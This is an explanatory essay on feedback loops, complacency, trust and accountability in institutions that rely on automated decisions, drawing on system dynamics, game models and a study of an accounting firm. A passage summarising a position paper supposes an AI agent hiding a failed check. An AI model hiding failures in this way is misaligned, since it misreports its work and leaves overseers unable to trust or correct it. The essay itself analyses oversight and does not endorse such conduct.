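# Reinforcing and balancing feedback in automated institutions, and what it does to trust

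## What feedback loops, trust and accountability are

A feedback loop is a series of causes and effects in which a change in one thing eventually changes that same thing again. A government agency that uses software to calculate welfare payments usually has one. When the software makes errors, some of the people who receive the wrong amount complain, staff trace the complaints to a fault in the program, and programmers fix it. The software then makes fewer errors, so fewer people have cause to complain.

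Agencies, courts, firms and markets increasingly depend on automated decision-making, in which software, from fixed rules to machine learning, makes or largely determines decisions about people. The software's results, the staff's checks and the public's reactions affect one another, forming feedback loops. Some of these loops remove errors, while others hide errors or weaken the skill of the people who would have found them. The public may go on trusting an institution long after it has stopped deserving trust. The terms for describing these loops come from system dynamics, which models how quantities in organisations and economies change over time, while those for trust and accountability come mostly from philosophy and public administration.

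### Loops, stocks and flows

Every link in a loop has a sign. A link is positive if a rise in the cause brings a rise in the effect, other things being equal, and negative if it brings a fall. In the welfare agency, more errors bring more complaints (positive), more complaints bring more repairs (positive), and more repairs bring fewer errors (negative). The sign of the whole loop depends on how many negative links it has, because each one reverses the direction of the change passing through it. A loop with an odd number of negative links opposes the original change and is called balancing, while a loop with an even number, or none, adds to the original change and is called reinforcing. The agency's loop has one negative link, so it is balancing.

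Now suppose staff decide how much to check by how reliable the software seems. More checks turn up more errors (positive), more discovered errors make the software seem less reliable (negative), and the more reliable it seems, the less staff check (negative). Because there are two negative links, the loop is reinforcing. A small drop in checking leads to fewer discovered errors, a better apparent record and a further drop in checking, though the software may be no better. Checking a system less because it has seemed reliable is usually called complacency.

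Both reinforcing and balancing loops can be useful or harmful. A reinforcing loop is useful when people see that a complaint led to a repair, so more of them complain and more repairs follow. A balancing loop can do harm if, for example, an agency tries to hold complaints at a fixed number by lengthening the complaint form whenever the number rises. The longer form reduces complaints without correcting the errors.

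A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains over time, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. The agency's backlog of uncorrected errors is a stock that grows with new errors and shrinks with corrections. Staff skill and public trust are also stocks, though much harder to measure. A stock changes only through its flows, so its current level depends on past flows. An agency that stops making errors today still has to correct those left from last year.

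### Delay and overshoot

Delay is the time between an error and the correction that answers it. Its effect on a balancing loop is easy to underestimate, and a small calculation shows why. Let E(t) be the backlog of errors in month t. Each month adds 100 new errors, and staff remove half of the backlog, but they work from a record that is two months old:

E(t+1) = E(t) + 100 − 0.5 E(t−2)

The backlog should settle at 200, because correcting half of it removes 100 errors, which matches the 100 new ones. The following figures are the equation's results for a backlog that starts empty, beside those for an agency whose records are up to date.

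| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record two months old | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 225 | 150 | 100 |
| Record up to date | 0 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 194 | 197 | 198 | 199 | 200 |

The backlog rises smoothly to 200 if staff use current records. With records two months old, it rises past 200, because in month 2, when 200 errors are waiting, staff still see the empty record from month 0. By month 6 the backlog is falling, but staff remove 175 errors that month, half of the 350 on the record from month 4. This is overshoot, correction that goes past its target because it acts on old information. The backlog falls to about 88 in month 10, rises to about 281 in month 15, and continues to rise and fall by smaller and smaller amounts.

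The swings shrink only because the correction is mild enough. If staff each month remove a fraction q of the backlog recorded k months earlier, the backlog settles only if q is less than 2cos(kπ/(2k+1)). *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) sets out this standard result for delays of two or more steps. For a two-month delay, the limit is about 0.62. At 0.7 the swings grow, and by month 8 the equation gives a negative backlog, which can only mean that staff have run out of errors to correct and either stand idle or start undoing sound decisions. For a twelve-month delay, the limit drops to about 0.13, so an agency working from year-old figures could safely remove only an eighth of the recorded backlog each month.

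Lawson and Braverman studied fishing and hunting quotas. In their model, managers set each harvest as a share of the population counted at an earlier harvest. The delay did not change the best possible yield. But when the counts were two or more harvests old, whether the population could sustain that yield depended on the length of the delay, and from some starting points the population died out.

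The systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked places to intervene in a system by how effective they are. She put the strength of balancing loops above the length of delays, and both above constants such as taxes and standards. She called the list a work in progress, and the backlog example suggests one qualification. When the delay is long, a stronger correction makes matters worse unless someone also shortens the delay.

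### Three accounts of slow decline

Unlike overshoot, which is visible, some combinations of loops produce a decline that people inside the institution may not notice for years. System dynamics has a set of common patterns, called archetypes, which Peter Senge's book *The Fifth Discipline* made popular. Two of them recur in automated institutions.

In "shifting the burden", people can respond to a problem with a quick remedy for the symptom or a slower remedy for the cause. Each remedy forms a balancing loop with the problem, because a worse problem prompts more of the remedy, which then reduces the problem. As Kim explains in *System Archetypes at a Glance*, the quick remedy relieves the pressure to try the slow one, and it often has side effects that make the slow one harder. These side effects create a third, reinforcing loop. More use of the quick remedy weakens the capacity for the slow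 one, the problem returns, and people use the quick remedy again.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* illustrates the pattern with a branch office of an insurance company. The branch receives a claim too complex for its staff, and the central office sends a team of experts. Everyone agrees that the company cannot afford such a team in every branch. But adjusters who want to work on difficult claims now have to move to the central office or join a competitor, and the most talented do. The branch struggles to replace them, so it receives more claims it cannot handle and calls on the experts more often. Training the local staff would have taken management time and attention, but it would have kept the skill in the branch. The structure is the same when software takes the place of the central experts.

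The story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens. The quick remedy isn't always a mistake. Kim warns that whether a remedy is symptomatic or fundamental often depends on one's perspective, and an insurer may do well to centralise rare claims. Losing the skill becomes dangerous when the institution still relies on it for something else, such as noticing when the experts or the software have got a claim wrong.

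"Eroding goals", which Kim calls "drifting goals", starts with a gap between an institution's goal and its performance. Staff can close the gap by improving performance or by lowering the goal. Suppose an agency aims for errors in no more than 2 per cent of its decisions and finds them in 3 per cent. If managers then set next year's target at 3 per cent because that is what the agency can manage, the gap disappears, and so does the reason to improve. If the rate later reaches 4 per cent, they can adjust the target again. Setting goals from past performance creates a reinforcing loop with no negative links. Worse performance lowers the goal, a lower goal reduces the effort to improve, and less effort worsens performance. Kim advises finding out what drives the choice of goal. A standard set from outside, for example by a court or a statute, is harder to lower in this way.

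In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described how work can drift towards danger without anyone deciding to lower a standard. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures push the work towards the safety limit. People constantly vary how they work to suit local conditions (Rasmussen compared this to the random motion of gas molecules), so they have many chances to find cheaper and easier methods that bring the work closer to that limit.

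Layers of protection can make the drift harder to see. When someone neglects one of several independent safeguards, nothing visible happens because the others still hold. Each person's margin of safety therefore depends on which safeguards people in other departments have already neglected. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate groups, each trying to keep local costs down, had made choices about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Together, those choices created the conditions for an accident that a single act then triggered. Rasmussen argued that blaming the last person to make a mistake therefore explains little, since some other ordinary slip would have had the same result later.

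His evidence came mostly from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. This is a weakness because organisations that came under the same pressures but stopped short of the limit do not appear in accident reports, so the reports cannot show how common the drift is or how fast it happens. The reports do support his account of why nobody saw it coming.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If designers widen the margin of safety, people adapt and use the extra room, and safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limit itself visible to the people working near it and let them practise handling it, on the principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". He also saw that the levels of a society react at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management and management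 faster than law. He reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. In the terms of the backlog example, this rule-making is a balancing loop with a very long delay.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Institutional trust is people's willingness to depend on an institution they cannot fully check, such as an agency, a court or a market. Trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. People form the attitude from whatever evidence reaches them, so their trust can differ from what the institution deserves. For example, a claimant may trust an agency whose errors are not yet known, or distrust one that corrected its errors last year.

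Trust also differs from reliance. According to the encyclopedia, trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them and relying on both their competence and their willingness to do what they are trusted to do. Many philosophers add that trust can be betrayed, whereas a person who relies on an alarm clock that fails to ring may be disappointed but is not betrayed. Some theorists, however, hold that trusting someone is simply judging the risk of relying on them to be low, which would leave no sharp line between trusting an official and relying on a clock.

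In automated institutions, the distinction between reliance and trust is useful because it shows whether a complaint is about the machine or the officials. When a program miscalculates a payment, a machine the claimant relied on has failed. But if officials know about the fault and keep demanding the money, the claimant has reason to feel betrayed by them. Repairing the program fixes the miscalculation but doesn't explain the officials' conduct.

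### Accountability, oversight and transparency

Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a decision, that someone can make them correct it, and that they bear consequences. This definition adds correction to the one in Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, separates accountability from merely supplying information. He treats correction as one of several consequences, but it is named separately here because it matters most to a person with a wrong bill.

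Under this definition, transparency alone does not make an agency accountable. An agency may publish its error rates every month even though no particular forum has to examine them and no one has to answer for them. If a forum does exist, it can use what the agency publishes.

Oversight means that people or bodies check what an automated system does and can change or stop it. Its most local form is override, the power of the person handling a case to replace the system's result. Oversight can exist without accountability, as when a night-shift operator can halt a system but never has to explain why they did or didn't. A minister, on the other hand, may have to answer to parliament for thousands of automated decisions that no one could have stopped at the time, which is accountability without oversight. Bovens similarly distinguishes control, which includes orders and incentives given in advance,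 from accountability, which concerns what someone has already done. He adds that people who expect to answer for their conduct often adjust it beforehand.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, a position paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that machines lack a person's anticipation of consequences. A human operator deciding whether to hide a failed check knows that they could lose their job or standing, and this affects the choice. If an AI agent hides one, engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off afterwards. Both are feedback, but only the human kind works through the actor's own stake in the outcome. DeBardeleben grants that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair. He partly accepts the objection that the law can hold the organisation liable, as it does for autopilots and medical devices,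 but argues that liability has to be translated into limits and records before the system acts, or it will take effect mainly after the harm.

Software also worsens what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. An automated decision may involve a supplier, a programmer, the manager who bought the system and the caseworker who sent the letter, and each can blame another. This is the reason for insisting that a named person or body be accountable.

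### When a fall in trust is correct

The philosopher Onora O'Neill told the Holberg Prize, in the interview *What ought we do?*, that trustworthiness is more important than trust, and that trust is the response. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the common aim of having more trust misconceived. If an agency's software starts sending more wrong bills, people who come to trust its letters less are judging it more accurately. They are also safer, because they check the figures, keep their records and appeal. Their appeals feed the balancing loop through which the agency corrects its errors. If they had kept trusting the letters, the errors would have stayed in the backlog, unreported. When a survey finds falling trust, the institution may therefore have become worse, or the public may have learned more about its existing faults.

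Distrust can also overshoot, because people judge an institution by what they last heard about it, and repairs get less news coverage than scandals. Moderate distrust leads people to complain more, but people who have lost all confidence that anyone will listen may stop complaining. The resulting drop in complaints then looks like success to the agency.

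## Mathematical models of checking, trust and controversy

A loop diagram shows that complacency can reinforce itself, but working out how quickly it does so, or what would stop it, requires numbers.

### How checking fades

Let c(t) be the share of cases that staff check in month t, and let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. If every check of a wrong decision finds the error, the errors found amount to c(t) × e of all cases. Suppose that habit lowers checking by a fraction r each month, while errors found raise it with strength g:

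c(t+1) = c(t) − r c(t) + g e c(t) = c(t)(1 − r + g e)

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Let r be 0.3, so that checking would fall by 30 per cent a month if staff found no errors. Let g be 5, so that finding errors in 1 per cent of cases adds five percentage points to the share checked. If the software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, the bracket equals 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and checking falls by 10 per cent a month.

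| Month | Cases checked | Errors found (share of all cases) | Errors missed (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 36% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 27% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 19% | 0.77% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 14% | 0.56% | 3.4% |

Over the year, the number of errors found by staff falls by almost three quarters, although the software is as bad as before. A manager who saw only that column would conclude that the software had improved.

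Checking holds steady only if g × e equals r, which here means an error rate of 6 per cent. Above that rate checking grows, and below it staff find too few errors to outweigh habit, so checking dies away. More accurate software can therefore leave more errors uncorrected. If the software is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, checking rises by a tenth each month, and within eight months staff check everything and catch every error. If it is wrong in only 4 per cent, staff eventually check almost nothing, and nearly all of the errors reach the public.

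The decay in checking also slows the response to a later rise in errors. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 10 per cent, so that checking grows by a fifth each month. If checking has been declining for one year, it takes seven months to return to 50 per cent. After two years of decline, it takes fourteen months, because staff make so few checks that they encounter the new errors slowly.

Some evidence supports both assumptions, that success lowers checking and that visible failure revives it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the system's work only at first: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an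 AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that nothing flagged, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the unflagged defects, while remaining confident in their judgement.

Habit can also change what people count as a check. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts such as treating code as correct if it passes its unit tests.

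None of this gives a value for r or g. Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers and everyday users over short periods, not caseworkers over a year, and they could not tell whether the renewed attention outlasts the failure that prompted it. Their experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that every check finds the error. If staff spot only half of the errors in the cases they check, the error rate needed to sustain checking doubles to 12 per cent. With software that is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, checking then falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent in a year. Staff who seldom check may also lose the skill to do it, as happened at one accounting firm, and would then spot even fewer errors.

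### Why a random sample breaks the loop

Suppose the agency requires staff to check a random tenth of all decisions each month, regardless of what they found the month before. The number of errors found then no longer affects the amount of checking, so finding few errors one month doesn't lead to fewer checks the next.

It also gives managers a better number to watch. In the model, dividing the errors found by the cases checked would give 4 per cent every month, so anyone who calculated this rate would see that the software had not improved. In a real office the rate is less reliable, because staff choose what to check. They may pick suspicious cases, which makes the software look worse than it is, or quick ones, which makes it look better. Random selection removes this bias.

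A larger sample reveals a change in the error rate sooner. An agency with 10,000 decisions a month would check 1,000 and find about 40 errors, though chance would usually move that count between 28 and 52. If the error rate doubled, the agency would find about 80 and could see the change within a month. An office with 500 decisions would check 50 and expect two errors. Four errors the next month could easily be luck, so a small office needs to check a larger fraction of its decisions or collect results for longer.

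Checking a random sample corrects few errors by itself. If the software gets 4 per cent of decisions wrong and checkers catch every error in a sample of one tenth, 3.6 per cent of all decisions still go out wrong. The errors stop only when someone uses the results to repair the software. Random selection also does not make checkers look carefully. If they catch only half the errors in the sample, the measured error rate will be 2 per cent instead of 4.

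### Public trust and controversy

The checking model does not include the public. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) modelled the loop outside the institution, between people's trust in automated public decisions and the controversies about those decisions. They wanted to know when a disturbance, such as a scandal, dies down and when it keeps growing.

Their equation for trust comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread, in which people are influenced by others but hold on to part of what they first believed:

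T(t+1) = A W T(t) + (I − A) T₁ + B S(t)

T(t) is a list of everyone's trust at step t, on a scale from 0 to 2. The matrix W records who listens to whom, and W T(t) lists the average trust of the people each person listens to. A contains each person's openness to influence, T₁ is the trust each person started with, and I is the identity matrix. Someone whose openness is 0.65 takes 65 per cent of their new trust from other people and 35 per cent from their own starting point. S(t) is the controversy each person perceives, and B is how strongly each person's trust reacts to it. A negative entry in B means controversy lowers that person's trust.

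The equation for controversy borrows from Hawkes processes, which describe events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) (α T(i) + β S(i)), summed over all steps i from 0 to t

Here μ is a constant background level of controversy, β is how much past controversy adds to new controversy, and α is the effect of trust. The memory factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past events lose weight. If γ is 0.5, their weight halves with each step.

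Lai and colleagues made the problem easier to solve by replacing the long sum with a single running memory, H(t). At each step, a fraction γ of the memory remains and α T(t) + β S(t) is added. Because current controversy, S(t), is μ plus the memory, a total of γ + β of the memory carries over to the next step. If γ + β is more than 1, controversy grows even if trust has no effect on it.

Together, the two equations multiply any departure from the resting state by the same matrix at every step:

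J = [ A W, B ; α I, (γ + β) I ]

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which a particular pattern of disturbance, called a mode, grows or shrinks at each step while keeping its shape. A factor of 0.9 shrinks the disturbance by a tenth, and a factor of 1.1 increases it by a tenth. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which produce swings that shrink only if the number's magnitude is below 1. Trust and controversy return to their resting state only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, so it is enough to check the largest.

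If everyone's trust reacts to controversy equally strongly, with strength b, the matrix splits into separate modes. Each has two eigenvalues λ, the solutions of

(n − λ)(γ + β − λ) = α b

where n is the factor by which the social network alone would multiply the mode. The simulated networks in the paper have a main mode with n of about 0.65. The next table applies the formula to that mode with b = −0.03, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5.

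| β | γ + β | Largest eigenvalue | What happens to a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.894 | Shrinks to 37% of its size in about 9 steps |
| 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.975 | Shrinks to 37% of its size in about 40 steps |
| 0.52 | 1.02 | 1.016 | Grows by 1.6% at every step |

Raising β from 0.40 to 0.48 makes recovery take more than four times as long, and raising it to 0.52 prevents recovery. An institution near the limit would still recover from each scandal, but more slowly than before, and the slowdown is hard to notice if scandals are rare.

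### What the simulations found

In the first version of the paper, Lai and colleagues simulated five people with randomly chosen starting trust. With γ at 0.5, they raised β from 0 to 1 in small steps. Trust and controversy settled when β was no higher than about 0.50 and diverged above that. Lengthening the memory had a similar effect. When they instead raised α, the influence of trust on controversy, from 0 to 0.5, the system stayed stable throughout.

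The paper also compares three kinds of network with ten people each. In the first, everybody listened to everybody at random. The second had two groups whose members mostly listened to their own group, and the third had a single opinion leader who received about 80 per cent of the others' attention. The two closed groups settled at different levels of trust, but the network made almost no difference to whether the system recovered. In the second version, across 50 random draws of each network, the largest eigenvalue stayed between 0.8489 and 0.8495, close to γ + β, which was 0.85. The paper also proves that if γ + β is well above everyone's openness to influence, and the links between trust and controversy are weak, no arrangement of the network can move the largest eigenvalue far from γ + β.

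From the mathematics and the simulations, Lai and colleagues drew four implications:

- A system with high trust can be fragile.
- A system with low trust can be stable.
- Stability neither measures nor guarantees fairness or legitimacy.
- The network changes how trust differs between people, but has little effect on recovery when controversy has a long memory.

### High trust and quick recovery

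Trust can be high and still fragile. People's starting trust T₁ and the background controversy μ determine the level at which trust settles, but neither appears in the matrix J, so they don't affect whether trust returns to that level after a shock.

Two imaginary towns show the difference. Both have the values of b, α, γ and n used above and a background controversy of 0.1. In the first town, people start with trust of 1.8 out of 2, and β is 0.48. In the second, they start with trust of 0.4, and β is 0.40. Solving the two equations for the resting state gives trust of about 1.31 in the first town and about 0.34 in the second. A survey would show far more trust in the first town, but after a scandal, trust there takes about 40 steps to recover most of its loss, compared with about 9 in the second.

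Recovery here means that trust returns to its previous level, whether or not the institution deserved that level. People in the second town quickly return to distrusting their institutions, and they may be right to, so quick recovery doesn't mean the town is better governed. A single survey measures the resting level of trust, but estimating the ability to recover takes repeated surveys before and after a shock.

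### Which way the trust loop runs

The weakest part of the model is the sign of the link from trust to controversy. Lai and colleagues make α positive, so more trust leads to more controversy. They reason that trusted systems attract attention, and that people who expect near-perfect automation react sharply when it fails. They call the positive sign a modelling choice, not an empirical finding, and acknowledge that it mixes the quality of trust with the amount of attention.

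With α positive and b negative, the loop between trust and controversy is balancing, because controversy lowers trust and lower trust then reduces controversy. The loop lowers the largest eigenvalues in the table above from 0.90, 0.98 and 1.02 to 0.894, 0.975 and 1.016, so it slightly helps recovery. The behavior the paper calls collapse comes almost entirely from controversy generating more controversy.

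The first version of the paper tells a different story in words. There, controversies erode trust, and lost trust makes further controversies more likely or more severe. This is the spiral that most people have in mind when they worry about a collapse of trust. It needs a negative α as well as a negative b, which makes the product α b positive and the loop reinforcing. The formula for a single mode then gives a condition for recovery that the paper does not state, on top of the requirement that γ + β be below 1:

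α b < (1 − n)(1 − γ − β)

With n at 0.65, the limit is 0.035 when β is 0.40 and 0.007 when β is 0.48. The product in the worked example is only 0.0015 in size, so reversing its sign does limited harm. When β is 0.48, the reversal means the disturbance takes about 64 steps instead of 40 to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size.

A stronger link changes the outcome. Suppose the product is 0.04 and β is 0.40. If the loop is reinforcing, the largest eigenvalue is 1.01 and the disturbance keeps growing, although controversy alone would have faded. If the loop is balancing, the same strength gives an eigenvalue of size 0.79, and trust swings but returns to its resting level within a few steps. A far stronger balancing loop would overshoot by more each time, as the agency with old records did. The runs in which Lai and colleagues raised α could not have produced the growing disturbance, because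 α was at most 0.5 and b at most 0.05, which kept the product at or below 0.025.

In this model, whether lost trust endangers an institution depends on whether distrust makes people publicize its mistakes more or less, and by how much. Nobody has yet estimated this effect for the model, and either direction is plausible. People who distrust an agency may read every mistake as proof of bad faith and spread the news, or they may expect nothing better and stay quiet. The balance probably depends on whether the agency's errors affect a few isolated claimants or reach the newspapers.

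The model is also linear. Past the stability limit, controversy grows without limit and trust can fall below zero, although the trust scale ends at zero and newspaper space is limited. In a linear model, even a huge scandal cannot make a stable system unstable, because only a change in the parameters can do that. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have modelled tipping points. They also have not fitted the parameters to data, so a step could be a day or a year. They propose fitting them to repeated surveys, platform data or administrative records, and do not accept simulations with language models as a substitute.

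The equations also omit any correction of mistakes by the institution, which matters for judging institutions. In the model, controversy fades because people forget, and trust recovers because they gradually return to their earlier beliefs. An agency that repaired its software would therefore follow the same curve as one that simply waited for the controversy to fade.

### When people can refuse or check

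People in this model react to an institution but cannot refuse it. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) adds that option. It simulates an aid organisation that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to decide how much to give each member of a community. The chance that a person accepts the service equals their trust, which changes with how good their services have been and how evenly the organisation has treated their neighbours. People with many neighbours were more likely to lose trust, because they saw more unequal treatment. When the organisation gave equal weight to saving resources and serving people, software that had to estimate people's trust from their behaviour produced the fairest results and the highest trust, but the organisation met its own goals less well.

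Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, added a developer who can exploit people's trust. They model a repeated game between users of AI systems and their developers, and define trust as checking less often. This definition is narrower than willingness to depend on someone, but it lets an observer measure trust by counting checks.

A developer makes either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. A user and a developer meet for a number of rounds, and the user follows one of five strategies:

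- Always use the system, without checking.
- Never use it.
- Check every round, and use the system only if it was safe in the round before ("tit for tat").
- Check every round until the system has been safe several times in a row, then use it and check only occasionally.
- Check every round until the system has been unsafe several times in a row, then stop using it and check only occasionally.

The next table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds, calculated with the values used in most of the paper's runs and the cost of a check set at 0.5. A user gains 4 from using a safe system and loses 0.8 from using an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 when someone uses the system, pays 0.5 for safety, and pays a penalty of 0.1 when someone uses an unsafe system. Users who change their behaviour do so after three rounds, and then check a quarter of the time.

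| User's strategy | User, safe system | Developer, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Relax after a good record | 3.76 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Give up after a bad record | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.32 | 0.39 |

If users never check, a developer earns more from an unsafe system (3.90) than from a safe one (3.50). If they do check, the unsafe system earns only 0.39, because they stop using it after one round. With these numbers, and if nobody refuses the system outright, the safe system is more profitable as long as at least about 11 per cent of users check. A small minority can therefore protect everyone else. But checking lowers each member's own payoff, so each would do better to stop while the others continue.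 Checks can then fade as they did in the agency, except that here a developer gains from it.

Bashir and colleagues modelled users and developers who gradually copied whichever strategies were earning more. When the cost of checking was low, users who give up after a bad record became the most common, and developers turned to safe systems. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Safe systems made checking seem wasteful, so more users stopped. Unsafe systems then became more profitable for developers, and the harm they did led users to start checking again. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking early on, developers exploited them, and users ended up refusing the systems altogether.

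The analysis found three simple states in which the population can stay for good:

- Nobody uses the systems and developers make unsafe ones. This state is stable if unsafe systems do users net harm.
- Everybody uses unsafe systems. This is stable if an unsafe system is still better for users than none and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody uses safe systems. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

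When unsafe systems do net harm and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the first and last of these are both stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts.

The cost of checking appears in none of these conditions, though it affects which state the population reaches and how quickly. This casts some doubt on the encouraging runs with a low checking cost, in which the penalty (0.1) was well below the cost of safety (0.5). Under the paper's conditions, a state in which every developer is safe cannot last with such a penalty, because users who never check keep an advantage over those who do. A low checking cost makes that advantage small and the decline slow, but a lasting result also needs a penalty high enough to make safety worthwhile.

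In another set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Safe development survived higher checking costs if the learners often tried strategies at random. At a checking cost of 2, 56 per cent of developers still made safe systems when learners experimented 10 per cent of the time, but nearly all made unsafe ones when learners experimented 1 per cent of the time. Random experiments kept a few users checking even when it did not seem worthwhile. The fixed sample has the same effect in an agency because it keeps some checks going regardless of what earlier ones found.

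Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should make checking easier, for example through accessible audits and standard documentation, and make penalties large enough to change developers' behavior. Both recommendations follow from the game, but the game only partly matches real institutions. Each developer is either safe in every round with a given user or unsafe in every round. No developer can build a good record and then cut corners once the user checks less, though that would be the obvious way to exploit such a user. Regulators appear only as a fixed penalty, and users always learn the truth when they check, unlike the programmers who missed silent defects.

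The game also depends on users being able to leave, which is realistic for someone choosing between commercial AI products. But a person whose benefits depend on an agency's software usually cannot refuse it, and the agency loses no income when that person stops trusting it. A claimant who checks a decision and finds it wrong can only complain or appeal, so the pressure to correct the software has to come from whoever hears the appeal.

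## An accounting firm that lost the skill to check its software

In the models above, people stop checking because it seems a waste of effort and start again when they meet errors, which assumes they still know how to check. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff no longer knew how.

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units keeps accounts for other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of equipment. The unit's accountants calculate depreciation, the amount by which assets such as buildings and machines lose value each year. In AccComp's country, company accounts and tax returns follow different depreciation rules, so accountants must track the difference between the two figures. If they neglect it for several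 years, a large mismatch can build up that is hard to trace to its source. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

Until 2008 they did much of it by hand. AccComp then bought a specialised program, FAMSyst (also a pseudonym). Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. Errors in the reports, which had been frequent, largely disappeared, and the tax authority had far fewer questions.

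### How the researchers built their model

The researchers came across the loss of skill by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general, about a year after the firm stopped using FAMSyst. Three experienced accountants told them they were struggling to do the depreciation work without it. The researchers changed the focus of their study and went back several times, the last in 2020. They held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at FAMSyst's vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms.

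Two of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by theme and compared their labels. The whole team then drew possible cause-and-effect diagrams and tested them against the transcripts. They settled on "shifting the burden", the archetype in which a quick remedy weakens the capacity for a slower one, and added links specific to the firm. They then showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing. This was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen people with an interest in skill loss and had sent them an explanation of the model beforehand.

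### Four loops

The model centres on "mindful conduction", the researchers' term for attentive work. For these accountants, it meant following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with tax law and examining the finished report. The next table lists the links in each loop and their signs.

| Loop | Links | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive work | Burden of the task → attentive work (+) → skill (+) → burden (−) | Balancing |
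| Reliance | Burden → reliance on the software (+) → burden (−) | Balancing |
| Skill loss, worker | Reliance → worker's complacency (+) → attentive work (−) → skill (+) → burden (−) → reliance (+) | Reinforcing |
| Skill loss, firm | Reliance → firm's performance (+) → managers' complacency (+) → enforcement of training (−) → attentive work (+) → skill (+) → burden (−) → reliance (+) | Reinforcing |

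The two balancing loops are competing ways to make a tiresome job easier. Accountants who work attentively get faster at it, but only after long practice, whereas FAMSyst made the job easier immediately.

The worker's loop began with the program's good record. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, saw "no danger" in relying on it, because it worked. As the accountants became complacent, all three parts of attentive work declined. They rarely opened the function that showed how FAMSyst had processed a figure. Amy, a colleague, often stopped listening during internal training because the program already handled what the trainer was explaining. The accountants also sent reports to the tax authority without examining them. If the authority queried an item, Mary, another accountant, copied her answer from text that FAMSyst supplied, so this outside check on the program received answers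 that came from the program itself.

As staff worked less attentively, they lost skill, which made the task harder to do by hand. Nobody noticed because nobody was doing it by hand. The firm was becoming more dependent on FAMSyst, with no visible sign that might have led someone to act.

The managers' decisions were part of the firm's feedback loop. FAMSyst freed the accountants for other work, and managers who saw higher output and no problems had little reason to insist on training. Their one precaution had been to appoint an accountant as "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the others. The courses were optional for the other accountants, and nobody tested what they knew.

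FAMSyst also had built-in explanations, a common remedy for excessive reliance. In the researchers' model, explanations can encourage attentive work, but they can also increase reliance. At AccComp they mostly increased reliance. The accountants felt safe because they could look up an explanation if they needed one, but they seldom looked.

### What revealed the loss

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to move all accounting to a single system, which had no functions for this kind of depreciation. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards and took much of the remaining knowledge with them.

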